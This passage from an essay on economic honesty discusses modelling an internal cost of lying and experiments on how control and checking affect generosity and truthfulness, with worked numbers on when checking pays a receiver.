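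Economists can respond to all these cases by adding an internal cost of lying to their models. Honest people then behave as if each lie carried a fine, and the inspection and signalling results still hold with a larger cost of falsehood. James's model of unwatched workers already includes such a cost.

If every honest act proves that the hidden cost was large enough, this reply can explain anything, and the claim that people lie when it pays cannot be wrong. The claim becomes testable only when someone says in advance what the cost depends on, and some versions that do so have failed. If the cost of lying were fixed, people would lie more as the stakes rose, but they hardly did so with dice, and with wallets they became more honest. A fixed cost also fails Abeler and colleagues' tests with chips and computers. The versions that survive require a cost that depends on who might be watching,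 what a lie would look like and what it would make of the person telling it. Researchers can measure some of that separately, as the wallet surveys tried to do, but they cannot yet calculate it from the terms of a deal as they can a fine.

### When checking makes people less honest

People's own reluctance to lie may also change when receivers start to check. Falk and Kosfeld tested a related effect in 2006. A worker had 120 points and could give any number of them to an employer, who received double. The employer could first either leave the choice open or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version. Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum, and many took it as a sign of distrust. If workers were purely selfish, they would give as little as possible, and the minimum would help the employer.

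In 2012, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner reported four repeats of the versions with the two lower minimums, with 476 participants. Most workers again disliked control, but the harm was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of the minimum. Kessler and Leider found in the same year that a minimum often did no harm if both sides had agreed to it. The effect is therefore real but probably smaller than the first experiment suggested. It also concerns generosity, not truthful claims. Falk and Kosfeld's employers restricted what workers could do, while most checks only reveal what people have done. In Abeler and colleagues' computer experiment, by contrast, people were more honest when someone could see the truth.

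In the opening section's example, where 90 per cent of claims were true, accepting everything was worth 10 per claim and checking everything was worth 14, after the cost of 4 per check. If checking offended some senders into lying, the receiver would still do better by checking unless the share of true claims fell below 70 per cent. If each check cost 1 instead of 4, the limit would be 55 per cent.

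Cheaper checks can do more damage if they offend people, because receivers will keep checking even when it greatly reduces honesty. If a check costs 1, a receiver gains slightly by checking even if that cuts true claims from 90 to 56 in every 100. Thirty-four deals that would have benefited both sides then fail, and the receiver has no reason to consider the senders' share of the loss.

How someone checks seems to matter as much as how often. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment in which control did less harm when an impersonal rule applied it to everyone than when one person imposed it on another. Basle-City's compulsory inspection of every car is a check of this kind, since it does not imply that any particular owner is lying. Yet the people in charge in the experiment were less willing to restrict others through a general rule than individually.
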